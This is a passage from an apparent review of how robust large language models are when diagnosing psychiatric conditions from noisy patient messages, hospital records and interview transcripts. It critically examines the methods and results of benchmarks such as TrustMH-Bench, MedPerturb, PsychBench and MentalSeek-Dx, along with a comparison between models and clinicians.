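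| Uncertain tone | I'm not sure how to explain this, or if I should even be asking. For the past three weeks I have felt low nearly every day. I sleep badly, I have no appetite, I am always tired and I cannot concentrate at work. I have never had a period of unusually high mood or energy. Maybe someone can tell me what to do? |
| Colorful tone | Oh wow, where do I start! For the past three weeks I have felt low nearly every day. I sleep badly, I have no appetite, I am always tired and I cannot concentrate at work, ugh! And no, I have never had a period of unusually high mood or energy! |

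Every version contains five symptoms (including low mood), a duration of three weeks and no history of mania. In the version with letter errors, four of the roughly 20 content words (about 20%) are misspelled.

Rewording a case without changing its facts takes care. In the uncertain version, the patient hedges only about whether to ask for help. "Maybe three weeks" would have made the duration unclear, and "I don't think I've ever been unusually high" would have left bipolar disorder possible. A program that deletes words at random might remove "never" and give the patient a history of mania. An LLM is less likely to drop that word, but it may invent details to make the story livelier.

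### TrustMH-Bench

In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the noise test that comes closest to psychiatric diagnosis. They tested six general-purpose models and six specialized for mental health or medicine, all at temperature zero. In one task, the models sorted Reddit posts from the SWMH dataset into five classes, such as depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. In the other, they replied to a person in distress, and GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 0 to 5 for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness.

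The researchers altered the texts with 18 methods, each at three intensities.

| What changes | Methods | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Deleting, inserting, replacing, repeating or swapping them, changing case, using lookalike characters | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Words | Spelling errors, abbreviations, changed word forms, deleting, inserting or replacing words, dropping common words such as "the" | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
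| Sentences | Inserting irrelevant text | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Changing active to passive voice or the reverse, altering negations, altering punctuation | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The letter rates understate how many words are damaged. If each letter has a 7% chance of an error, a six-letter word has about a 65% chance (0.93⁶) of staying intact, so roughly one such word in three is damaged. By comparison, the high setting for spelling errors damages one word in five.

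Every model's accuracy on the Reddit posts fell markedly as the noise increased. Simpsybot, a counseling model, did worst, dropping from 50% to 21%, about the level of random guessing among five classes. On the support task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst. Its average rating fell from 4.59 to 1.92, and its empathy rating fell from 4.9 to 1.3.

The next table gives each model's score on the clean texts and its robustness rank, where 1 is the most robust. The paper's ranking appears to have the two task labels swapped, because it puts Claude last on classification and Simpsybot last on support, the reverse of the results in the paper's text. The ranks below follow the paper's text.

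| Model | Posts: clean accuracy | Posts: robustness rank | Support: clean rating | Support: robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 74% | 1 | 4.95 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 3 | 4.59 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 10 | 4.63 | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69% | 6 | 4.45 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66% | 9 | 4.28 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 5 | 4.18 | 10 |
| PsycoLLM | 57% | 8 | 3.23 | 1 |
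| SoulChat2 | 56% | 11 | 3.14 | 2 |
| Meditron3-70B | 56% | 4 | 3.55 | 5 |
| MentaLLaMA | 55% | 7 | 3.49 | 9 |
| Simpsybot | 50% | 12 | 3.39 | 3 |
| Meditron3-8B | 50% | 2 | 3.54 | 4 |

The ranks seem to reflect how much of its clean score a model kept, since Meditron3-8B comes second on the posts with one of the two lowest starting scores. A high rank therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high score. PsycoLLM is the most robust model on the support task partly because its clean score was lower than GPT-5.1's, which left it less room to fall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is third on one task and last on the other, so robustness on one task is a poor guide to robustness on another. Claude may also have replied to badly garbled messages by asking what the person meant, which would be sensible but would earn a low mark for empathy.

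Some of the drop in accuracy may not be model error. At the high setting, random deletion would remove the word "never" from the complaint above one time in five, and the altered negations could reverse other facts. A model that then changed its answer would be reading the text correctly. Xiong and colleagues did not ask clinicians to classify the damaged posts, so nobody knows how many remained classifiable. They also link the drops to the intensity of the noise without identifying a particular kind, so it is unclear whether misspellings or missing words caused them.

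The classification task also differs from diagnosis because each post's label comes from the forum in which it appeared, not from a clinician's assessment. TrustMH-Bench has a more clinical task, in which models rate depression severity in 1,339 labeled Chinese dialogues, and GPT-5.1's ratings correlated at 0.82 with the reference ratings. But the noise test did not include those dialogues.

### Tone in general medicine: MedPerturb

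The most careful work on tone concerns general medicine. MedPerturb, published in June 2025, started from 200 cases: notes on cancer patients with an attached message, health questions from Reddit, and vignettes from medical exams and dermatology. In the first two groups, the researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the text in an uncertain or colorful tone. They turned the vignettes into conversations between two AI agents and then into summaries of those conversations. This produced 800 texts.

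For each text, four models (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) answered three yes-or-no triage questions about home care, visits, and tests or referrals. Thirty-six medical students answered the same questions, with three students per text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

To measure stability, Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information, which expresses how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the altered one:

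$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the answer to the original, $b$ is the answer to the altered version, and $P(a,b)$ is the share of cases with that pair of answers. The mutual information between the two answers was significantly higher for the students than for the models on nearly every question and alteration, and the researchers conclude that gender and style influence LLMs more than they influence people.

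That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended more tests. A model that answers yes in 5% of cases and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.29 bits, the maximum for that split. A student who answers yes half the time and changes 10% of the answers, equally in both directions, reaches 0.53 bits and so would look more stable than the model. A flip rate would have avoided this problem.

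The style rewrites also added material. Uncertain versions were 62% longer than the original Reddit questions and 56% longer than the cancer notes, and colorful versions were 45% and 47% longer, respectively. In one example, a woman on chemotherapy writes that she almost passed out getting out of bed. In the uncertain version, she thinks she might have almost passed out and suggests low blood pressure as a cause. In the colorful version, she asks whether she should go to the emergency room. A doctor could reasonably treat these as slightly different cases.

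The results reversed when an AI reorganized the content. The students recommended home care over 30% more often after reading a summary than after reading the original vignette, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. Some of the students' changes may have been justified, since the conversations and summaries can leave out clinical findings. A hospital that uses an LLM to summarize patients' stories for clinicians would therefore need to test the clinicians' decisions as well as the model's.

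### The triage comparison with physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity*, published in September 2026, repeats the gender and tone tests with qualified doctors. Gourabathina and colleagues collected 226,191 responses from five models and 7,356 annotations from ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. GPT-4o rewrote the cases using hand-picked examples. The correct answer to each question was the majority vote of three physicians on the original text.

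Unlike the physicians, most of the models were unsteady across the rewrites. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B lost more accuracy when the tone changed than when the gender did. Qwen2.5-32B lost almost 16 percentage points with the colorful tone, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 under every kind of rewrite. The following table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, for only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same.

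| Rater | Average | Manage at home | Needs a visit | Needs a test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The home-care figure for DeepSeek-R1-32B is probably a misprint, since −10.7 would fit its average and −0.7 does not.

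Much of the physicians' steadiness comes from the selection, which dropped every case on which their majority changed. But GPT-4o also lost much more than the physicians under changes of tone when all the cases counted, so the selection doesn't explain the whole difference. The scoring of the original texts also favors the physicians, because each physician's vote helped set the correct answer. With three voters and two possible answers, at least two physicians always match the majority.

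Google's medical model MedGemma-27B is the exception. It never lost more than 3.6 points under any rewrite, but it was the least accurate of the five models on the original texts. GPT-4o was the most accurate on those texts but dropped under the colorful tone, so choosing a model on either accuracy or robustness alone would miss a weakness. Training on medical text might explain MedGemma's steadiness, but a single model isn't enough evidence to establish that.

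Tone may also have had a greater effect than gender partly because the rewrites changed more text and covered different kinds of cases. Swapping a patient's gender changes a handful of words, while changing the tone alters most of the message. The researchers applied the tone rewrites only to the Reddit questions and cancer notes, 295 cases in all, and the gender rewrites to all four of their sources.

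### How much would have changed anyway

Some of these changes may be run-to-run variation. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, measured this variation for questions about medical treatments. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same summaries of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment worked, phrasing the question positively ("Does X work for Y?") or negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"). Another LLM then judged whether each answer favoured the treatment.

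Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, while answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the time. The effect of framing was statistically significant but accounted for only about 4 of the 28 points of disagreement. Without repeating the same question, an experimenter would have attributed all 28 points to the wording. The models ran at their default randomness settings, which is closer to how patients use them than a setting of zero.

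Yun and colleagues also compared technical questions with plain-language ones and found no significant difference in how much framing affected the models' answers. This does not support the idea that everyday wording makes models easier to sway, though plain language is not the same as slang.

### Typos that changed almost nothing

Spelling mistakes look less harmful in an audit from November 2026. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested decision models, which build on language models but return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. One task was sorting invented emergency department notes into immediate, urgent and non-urgent. Typos altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the content words but never negations such as "not" and "never", which avoids one of the main problems with TrustMH-Bench. The models gave identical results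 when a request was repeated, so run-to-run variation can't have caused any changed decisions.

Tev1-0.8B, the smallest Qwen-based model with 0.8 billion parameters, changed its triage answer in at most 3% of the 150 notes when 20% typos were added. The same typos changed 17% and 28% of its answers on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Delaunay attributes the difference to redundant clues in the triage notes. A note that lists chest pain, very low blood pressure and clammy skin still describes an emergency if one of the three is illegible. If three separate words each point to the same answer and each has an independent 20% chance of damage, all three are damaged less than 1% of the time.

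The explanation is plausible, but the result is limited. Tev1-0.8B sorted only 62% of the original notes correctly, and it mostly repeated the same answers, including the wrong ones, when the wording changed. Removing capitals and punctuation changed 11% of its triage answers, more than the heaviest typos did, although its accuracy rose slightly. Delaunay also made the notes by combining neutral filler with planted clinical signs, which are presumably easier to find than signs in a patient's own message.

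Typos affected larger models less. Across the three tasks combined, a 20% typo rate flipped 16% of Tev1-0.8B's answers, 8% of those from a 4-billion-parameter model by the same company, and 6% of Nimble-9B's. Adding an irrelevant sentence flipped between 2% and 7% of answers, depending on the model.

Redundancy would protect only part of a psychiatric diagnosis from typos. In the complaint above, low mood, poor sleep and tiredness all suggest depression, so a reader who missed one would still get the general picture. But "three weeks" and "never had a period of unusually high mood" each appear once, and nothing else in the text would reveal either fact. In the MentalBench experiments, models often went wrong when a single fact of this kind decided between two disorders. Typos that affected only those words could matter much more than the triage result suggests, but Delaunay's test did not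 vary where the typos fell.

### The Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark

Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025), in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, tested how noisy text affects diagnosis. To build their Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark, they drew sets of symptoms from a general medical dataset and had an LLM describe each set three times, with no noise, medium noise and heavy noise, producing 3,600 groups of three texts. They then trained three small models on clean texts and tested them on all three versions.

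| Text | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Medium noise | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Heavy noise | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

The drops are real, but noise is only one possible cause. Text length is another. The medium-noise texts are 80 to 220 words long and the heavy-noise texts 150 to 390, while the printed clean example has fewer than 30. A model trained only on short, plain descriptions may do worse on long ones whatever their style. A fair comparison would have included long texts without noise. ClinicalBERT also did better on heavy noise than on medium noise, so more noise did not always mean more errors.

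The rewriting also changed the clinical picture. In the published example, the correct diagnosis is psoriasis, and the clean text mentions sensitive skin and dented nails. The heavy-noise version adds terrible itching, hives from a new scarf, pollen and a new cat. An allergy is now a reasonable answer, but the benchmark would mark it wrong. This kind of noise mixes irrelevant chatter with misleading symptoms.

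The results for these three models are also weak evidence about the LLMs that patients use. BERT and ClinicalBERT predate today's LLMs, and Flan-T5 is small by current standards. All three had learned a fixed set of answers from clean examples. GPT-5.1 or Claude would not be trained this way, and its training data include vast amounts of informal writing, so rambling would probably hurt its performance less. Mama and colleagues did not test any model of that kind. The conditions studied are not mainly psychiatric either.

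### Which noise matters most

On this evidence, a change of tone is the kind of noise most likely to change an LLM's answer. It had a more harmful effect than gender cues in the triage comparison, and the effect persisted when physicians saw no reason to change their recommendation. Added content also matters, but it is hard to separate from tone because LLM rewrites often change the tone and add content at the same time. For larger models, spelling mistakes matter less than tone or added content, unless they damage a large share of the words or the one fact that decides the case. This ranking is tentative because no experiment compared all these kinds of noise on the same cases with the same models.

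This evidence also comes almost entirely from outside psychiatry, but in psychiatric diagnosis tone may itself be informative. Indecisiveness is part of one of the DSM symptoms of depression, and excited, rapid talk is a sign of mania. A clinician who reads the colorful version of the complaint above might reasonably ask more about past high moods, even though the patient denies them. Psychiatrists can't ignore an exclamation mark as safely as triage doctors can, so a psychiatric test of tone would need psychiatrists to read the same rewritten texts.

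Of these experiments, only TrustMH-Bench used mental health texts, and its classification task scored models against forum labels. None took cases with a clinician's psychiatric diagnosis, changed only the wording and counted how often a model's diagnosis changed. It is therefore largely unknown how well current LLMs withstand noise when diagnosing depression or any other psychiatric condition.

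## Hospital admission notes: 9,923 inpatient records from China

Hospital notes contain less noise than patients' own messages because clinicians write them. They also describe real people, whose illnesses may not fit one diagnosis neatly. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the notes of 9,923 inpatients from six psychiatric centers across China.

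### From admission note to discharge diagnosis

The patients were in hospital between July 2017 and July 2024. Psychiatrists wrote the notes at admission, recording the main complaint, the history of the illness and a psychiatric examination covering appearance, mood, thinking, memory and insight (whether the patient recognizes being ill). The researchers deleted only the name of the admission diagnosis from the notes. They added the patient's age and sex and a one-sentence prompt in Chinese asking for the most likely diagnosis. The prompt had no examples, list of options or instruction to reason step by step.

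The reference standard was the main diagnosis at discharge, which a senior physician had confirmed. By then the staff had observed the patient for the whole stay, but the models received only the admission note, so some errors were unavoidable. For example, if a patient arrives depressed and becomes manic in the third week, the admission note may contain no sign of bipolar disorder.

In January 2025, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GPT-4 was already almost two years old, so the results do not describe current models.

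### Partly correct answers

Two psychiatrists gave each answer 2 points if it matched the ICD-10 diagnosis exactly, 1 if it was a near miss and 0 if it was wrong. They did not know which model had written each answer, and their scores agreed well (kappa 0.82).

A model earned 1 point for answering "anxiety disorder" when the patient had generalized anxiety disorder. It also earned 1 point for diagnosing schizophrenia in a patient with schizotypal disorder, a lasting pattern of odd beliefs and behavior that stops short of schizophrenia. The first answer is correct but vague, while the second is a different and more serious diagnosis. The published examples don't include a model diagnosing depression in a bipolar patient, so it is unclear whether that common and risky mistake earned a point.

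| Model | Exactly right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.7% | 16.3% | 12.0% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 69.3% | 17.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.8% | 16.1% | 15.2% |

GPT-4's strict accuracy, which counts only exact matches, was 71.7%. The paper also reports a lenient F1 score, which counts partly correct answers as correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, so it is low if either is low. For disorders that begin in childhood, GPT-4 had a PPV of 0.96 but a sensitivity of 0.59, and its F1 was 0.73. Averaged over all the categories, with more weight for the common ones, GPT-4's lenient F1 was 0.881.

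That figure adds little to the table, since 88.0% of GPT-4's answers were at least partly right. The 16-point gap between strict and lenient accuracy comes from answers that were in the right area but missed the specific diagnosis. Lenient scoring also gives credit for vague answers. A program that replied "mood disorder" to every note would be at least partly right for 37% of the patients.

### Which disorders the models confused

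The table groups the patients by ICD-10 category.

| Category | Patients | GPT-4 exactly right | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-3.5 exactly right | GLM-4-Plus exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 3,646 | 75.1% | 9.5% | 72.8% | 70.7% |
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 2,470 | 77.2% | 4.2% | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| Anxiety and stress-related disorders | 1,991 | 67.6% | 16.8% | 68.7% | 64.3% |
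| Behavioral and emotional disorders beginning in childhood | 635 | 44.9% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 44.4% |
| Organic disorders, such as dementia | 597 | 66.0% | 8.5% | 56.6% | 69.5% |
| Substance use disorders | 243 | 85.6% | 5.3% | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Intellectual disability | 177 | 69.5% | 18.1% | 46.9% | 74.0% |
| Personality disorders | 86 | 68.6% | 27.9% | 23.3% | 41.9% |
| Eating disorders and similar conditions | 70 | 68.6% | 28.6% | 58.6% | 71.4% |
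| Developmental disorders, such as autism | 8 | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 75.0% |

The paper doesn't report which category each wrong answer fell into, but its sensitivity and PPV figures allow an estimate. GPT-4 diagnosed a mood disorder in about 3,850 patients. Roughly 550 of them had something else, which accounts for nearly half of its wrong diagnoses. About 260 other errors were false diagnoses of schizophrenia or a related disorder, and about 160 were false diagnoses of anxiety or stress-related disorders. Low mood accompanies most psychiatric illnesses, so it is not surprising that false diagnoses of mood disorder were the most common.

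GPT-3.5 also misdiagnosed 64% of personality disorders, often as mood disorders. GPT-4 did much better on personality disorders. Its weakness was overdiagnosing autism and similar conditions. It recognized them in all eight patients who had them but also diagnosed them in about 18 who did not, for a PPV of 31%. Most of the 18 had a behavioral disorder of childhood, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and a few had an intellectual disability.

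The paper's results for GLM-4-Plus on childhood disorders are inconsistent. By the paper's counts, 57% of these patients got an answer that was at least partly right, but its table of F1 scores lists the model's lenient sensitivity for them as 96%. The paper also reports an unweighted average F1 across categories of 0.655 for GPT-4 and 0.410 for GPT-3.5, but averaging its ten category scores gives 0.79 and 0.70. The published values match the sum of the ten scores divided by 12 for GPT-4 and 17 for GPT-3.5, so the software probably averaged in zeros for categories that a model named but no patient had. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, but by much less than the published averages suggest.

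### Older and younger patients

| Age | Patients | GPT-4 exactly right | GPT-3.5 exactly right | GLM-4-Plus exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or under | 1,881 | 61.0% | 59.3% | 53.7% |
| 18 to 35 | 2,468 | 70.0% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 36 to 59 | 3,695 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| 60 or over | 1,879 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 79.5% |

All three models did best on the oldest patients and worst on adolescents. Sun and colleagues suggest that older patients have longer, steadier illnesses and fuller records, while young people's symptoms fluctuate. That is plausible, but the mix of disorders could explain much of the difference. All three models were weak on disorders that begin in childhood, and many of the 635 patients with those disorders were presumably under 18. If all of them were, GPT-4 would have been exactly right for 69% of the remaining adolescents, about the same as for young adults.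 The mix of disorders probably had a smaller effect than this, because some of the 635 may have been adults. The paper doesn't break down the disorders by age.

The coding rules may add to the problem. ICD-10 has separate codes for some emotional disorders that begin in childhood, so a model that diagnosed an ordinary anxiety disorder in an anxious 13-year-old could lose points even if it had interpreted the case correctly. Neither explanation accounts for the steady improvement with age among adults, from 70% in the youngest group to 79% in the oldest.

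### The 2,896 missing records

The researchers started with 12,819 records and excluded 2,896 (23%) because the record was incomplete or the diagnosis unclear. This is reasonable for scoring answers against a reference standard, since an unclear diagnosis can't serve as one. But it removes the patients for whom a clinician would most want help and on whom a model is most likely to make mistakes.

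Excluding these records could have a large effect on accuracy. GPT-4's overall accuracy would have been 67% if it had been exactly right on half of them, and 56% if it had been right on none. This calculation doesn't work for some of the excluded patients, because the right response was to give no diagnosis. The prompt asked for the most likely diagnosis and didn't mention abstaining. Mentioning it might not have been enough, since most models in the test by Presacan and colleagues often diagnosed undecidable notes even when told to abstain.

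The exclusion also relies on hindsight, because nobody knows on the day of admission which patients will leave with a clear diagnosis. A model running on every new admission would probably score below 71.7%.

### What the psychiatrist had already done

If a patient complains that the neighbors talk about him through the wall all night, the admission note might record auditory hallucinations, delusions of reference and no insight, which is almost a diagnosis of psychosis. The clinician who wrote the note has already done the hardest part of the work, deciding whether the neighbors really are talking. The MentalBench self-reports tested this step only in part, because Song and colleagues kept the essential symptoms in them, and the hospital study has no version of its notes in the patients' own words.

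*Diagnosing Psychiatric Patients* (Ahammed, Mukherjee and Obermaisser, 2025) used even more processed input, giving Meta's Llama 3.1 8B six German emergency cases as vital signs and true-or-false flags. Llama got five right, but its answer matched the flag for psychiatric symptoms in all six cases.

The notes also contained drug names. Lithium suggests bipolar disorder, and clozapine is usually prescribed for schizophrenia that other drugs haven't controlled. Sun and colleagues read a subset of the cases and found no phrases that consistently gave away the diagnosis, but they acknowledge that mentions of these two drugs may have raised accuracy in some categories. Rerunning the models with the drug names removed would have measured the effect.

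The study also has no human comparison, which matters because psychiatrists often disagree about the same patient. The deleted admission diagnoses could have provided one, since how often they matched the discharge diagnoses would show how 71.7% compares with the first opinions of the psychiatrists who wrote the notes.

More encouragingly, none of the three models differed significantly in accuracy between the six centers. With about 1,650 records per center on average, a large difference would probably have been visible. But all six were Chinese psychiatric centers that used a standard format for the examination, so the result may not apply to general hospitals or other countries.

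### Lower scores with more specific diagnoses

Two other tests on Chinese hospital records found much lower accuracy. *PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 300 inpatient records from hospitals in Beijing, Wuhu and Dali. The models had to choose from 77 ICD-10 codes that specify the subtype, such as bipolar disorder with a current depressive episode and no psychotic symptoms. A model earned half a point for the right disorder with the wrong subtype. GPT-4 scored highest at 56%, and the average was 49%. Under similar scoring, GPT-4 would have scored about 80% on the 9,923 records, although the two studies don't define "partly correct" identically.

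*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, up to November 2025, on 712 records. It used ICD-11, the successor to ICD-10, and gave each model a list of 16 broad categories and 76 specific disorders.

| Model | Right category | Right disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.2% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 83.2% | 52.7% |
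| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.7% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.1 named the right disorder for 38% of patients with mood disorders and 41% with psychotic disorders, while GPT-4 was exactly right for more than 75% of such patients in the larger study. The gap does not show that GPT-5.1 is the weaker model, because the researchers chose its 712 records to represent many disorders evenly, so common and typical illnesses counted for less. GPT-5.1's answers also had to match an entry on the list word for word, whereas psychiatrists judged GPT-4's free-text answers. Accuracy on hospital records seems to depend at least as much on the choice of patients and labels as on the model.

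The smaller test also excluded records with incomplete examinations, ambiguous conclusions or more than one disorder, but one of its printed examples is still hard to diagnose. A 39-year-old woman has had low mood and poor sleep for six days and is in hospital for the fourth time. The reference diagnosis is recurrent depressive disorder. One medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, suggested bipolar II disorder, partly because of her family history, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that it was a first depressive episode. Both were wrong by the reference standard. But the printed record doesn't include the reasons for her earlier admissions, and six days is shorter than the two weeks a depressive episode normally requires, so a careful reader might well decline to diagnose her from this text alone.

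### What kinds of errors the models made

Sun, Yang and colleagues took 20 wrong answers from each of their 18 models and had 12 psychiatrists sort them by type.

| Error | Share of 360 wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong inference: the model noted the symptoms but drew the wrong conclusion | 25% |
| Identification failure: the model listed possible diagnoses without the correct one | 22% |
| Symptom omission: the model left out important symptoms | 21% |
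| Typing errors in the name of the diagnosis | 7% |
| Refusal to answer | 4% |

The remaining 21% of errors were overprediction (several diagnoses with no clear main one), wrong answers without any reasoning, and other mistakes. The paper's text doesn't give a separate figure for overprediction, but it can't exceed this 21%. This test was unlikely to show the over-diagnosis seen with textbook vignettes, because each patient had exactly one correct diagnosis and the models had to choose one.

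The shares are also pooled across all 18 models, many of them small or weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much less accurate ClinicalGPT-R1 contributed 20 errors each, so the table doesn't show the error pattern of either one. Separate percentages for each model would have meant little, since one answer would be worth 5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues sorted the diagnostic errors by the clinical fact that the model had misjudged. Misjudged symptoms accounted for 64% of the errors, the course of the illness for 18%, its severity for 11% and unclear answers for 6%. The models missed or misread psychotic symptoms and failed to recognize depressive or manic symptoms in bipolar patients. When they misjudged the course, they often confused a first depression with a recurrent one, as GPT-OSS-120B did with the 39-year-old woman.

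### Longer records

In PsychBench, the effect of record length on accuracy depended on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Models with a window of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) became steadily less accurate as records grew longer. Models with windows of 32,000 tokens or more also lost accuracy at first but improved again once records passed about 6,000 words. Wang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which the extra information eventually outweighs the difficulty of finding it.

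They compared different patients, however, rather than the same record at different lengths. Patients with long records have often been ill for years, which may make diagnosis easier because the pattern is established, or harder because several illnesses overlap. Cutting each patient's record to different lengths would separate the effect of length from these differences between patients.

In another PsychBench task, the researchers asked models multiple-choice questions about long hospital records and noted where in the text each answer was. For most of the models with larger context windows, accuracy fell most when the answer lay between 20% and 40% of the way through. The only mention of a past manic episode could easily fall in that part of a psychiatric history and be missed. The task tested fact retrieval, though, so it doesn't show how often this happens in diagnosis.

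### Attempts to improve the diagnoses

Asking models for step-by-step reasoning lowered diagnostic accuracy in PsychBench. When Sun, Yu and colleagues tried it on 200 of their records, they saw a gain of 2 to 3 points, which is only four to six patients.

Additional medical training did not reliably help either. HuatuoGPT2, trained on medical text, diagnosed no better in PsychBench than a general model built on the same base. Training on psychiatric records helped much more. Sun, Yang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on about 14,000 psychiatric records, teaching it to choose a category, list candidate disorders and then compare them. Its accuracy on specific disorders rose from 30% to 70%, more than 10 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on the same kind of records without these steps raised accuracy only to 47%.

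To prepare the training records, the team had DeepSeek-R1 assign each one a diagnosis and then rewrite the text to fit, removing symptoms that didn't belong and inventing any essential criteria that were missing. This is a concern because a model trained only on cases that meet every criterion might diagnose incomplete notes too readily. The benchmark can't test for this because it excludes such notes.

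PsychBench also tested whether GPT-4 can help psychiatrists. Sixty psychiatrists worked on a sample of 100 cases with and without its answers, and two experts scored their diagnoses, differential diagnoses and choice of drugs. The average total score for junior psychiatrists rose from 22.9 to 26.3 with GPT-4, while the gains for intermediate and senior psychiatrists were small and not statistically significant. Most of the benefit was outside the main diagnosis, on which psychiatrists at every level usually earned full marks without help.

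Junior psychiatrists also took 293 seconds per case with GPT-4, compared with 536 without it. But according to the paper, the assisted psychiatrists revised their earlier answers after seeing GPT-4's. If they had already read the case, some of the time saved, and perhaps some of the improvement in scores, came from reading it a second time.

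## Interview transcripts: language models against 108 clinicians

A model reading an interview transcript must work out which remarks amount to symptoms, because a transcript, unlike a hospital note, records the conversation itself. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues tested this step separately from diagnosis in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026). They had ten models rate 100 symptoms from the transcripts of three interviews and compared the ratings with those of 108 clinicians who had watched the interviews on video.

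### Three acted interviews and 100 symptoms

The symptoms come from the AMDP system, a manual widely used by psychiatrists in German-speaking countries. According to Stieglitz, Haug and colleagues (2017) in *Comprehensive Psychopathological Assessment*, the examiner decides, in order, whether the symptom can be assessed in this patient, whether there is enough information, whether the symptom is present, and how severe it is. Rating a symptom absent requires as much information as rating it present, and an examiner who lacks that information must record the gap and return to the question later. Lenz and colleagues left out severity, so each symptom could be rated absent, present or not assessable. The "not assessable" rating allows abstention on individual symptoms.

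One trained performer played three patients, one with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia, and improvised the answers in interviews of 24 to 33 minutes with AMDP-trained psychiatrists. Because no real patients were involved, the team could send the transcripts to commercial models, which privacy rules would otherwise have prevented.

The clinicians worked at three German hospitals. About 71% were doctors still training as specialists, and half had three years or less of experience in psychiatry. Most rated one video and had to finish within 15 minutes of its end. Three senior psychiatrists who teach the AMDP system set the reference standard, spending about three hours on each video and discussing it until they agreed. The models, the newest from late 2025, rated each interview three times, and the study used the most common rating.

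### A narrow lead over the average clinician

The table shows the share of ratings that matched the panel's, with the models reading the AMDP definitions alongside the transcript.

| Interview | Clinicians' average | Range among clinicians | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.79 | 0.36–0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Mania | 0.68 | 0.37–0.83 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
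| Schizophrenia | 0.58 | 0.36–0.79 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.68 | 0.36–0.89 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.1 scored at the 64th percentile of the clinicians. None of its three leads was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Its lead on mania came closest (P = .03, against a threshold of .017), but that P value overstates the evidence because the test compared GPT-5.1 with simulated raters who got each symptom right or wrong independently. Such raters differ from one another much less than the real clinicians did. About 7% of the clinicians scored above GPT-5.1 on mania.

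Selection also inflates GPT-5.1's lead, because Lenz and colleagues chose it for the main comparison after it had done best on these same three interviews. They call the results "exploratory upper bounds". The average model did worse than the average clinician.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate than the clinicians' most common answer, which was wrong on 69 of the 300 ratings (77% accuracy), while GPT-5.1 was wrong on 84. Most of the difference comes from the depression interview, where GPT-5.1 made 20 errors and the most common answer made 11. The most common answer is more accurate than the average clinician because individual mistakes cancel out among the 39 to 53 people who rated each video. GPT-5.1's rating was also a vote, but among three runs of one model, which presumably share most of their mistakes. A patient usually sees one clinician, so the comparison with the average clinician is closer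 to ordinary practice. Still, pooling the clinicians' answers improved accuracy by nine points over the average clinician, compared with four points for using GPT-5.1.

### Different kinds of error

| Panel's rating | Wrong rating | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | 9 | 14 |
| Absent | Not assessable | 28 | 3 |
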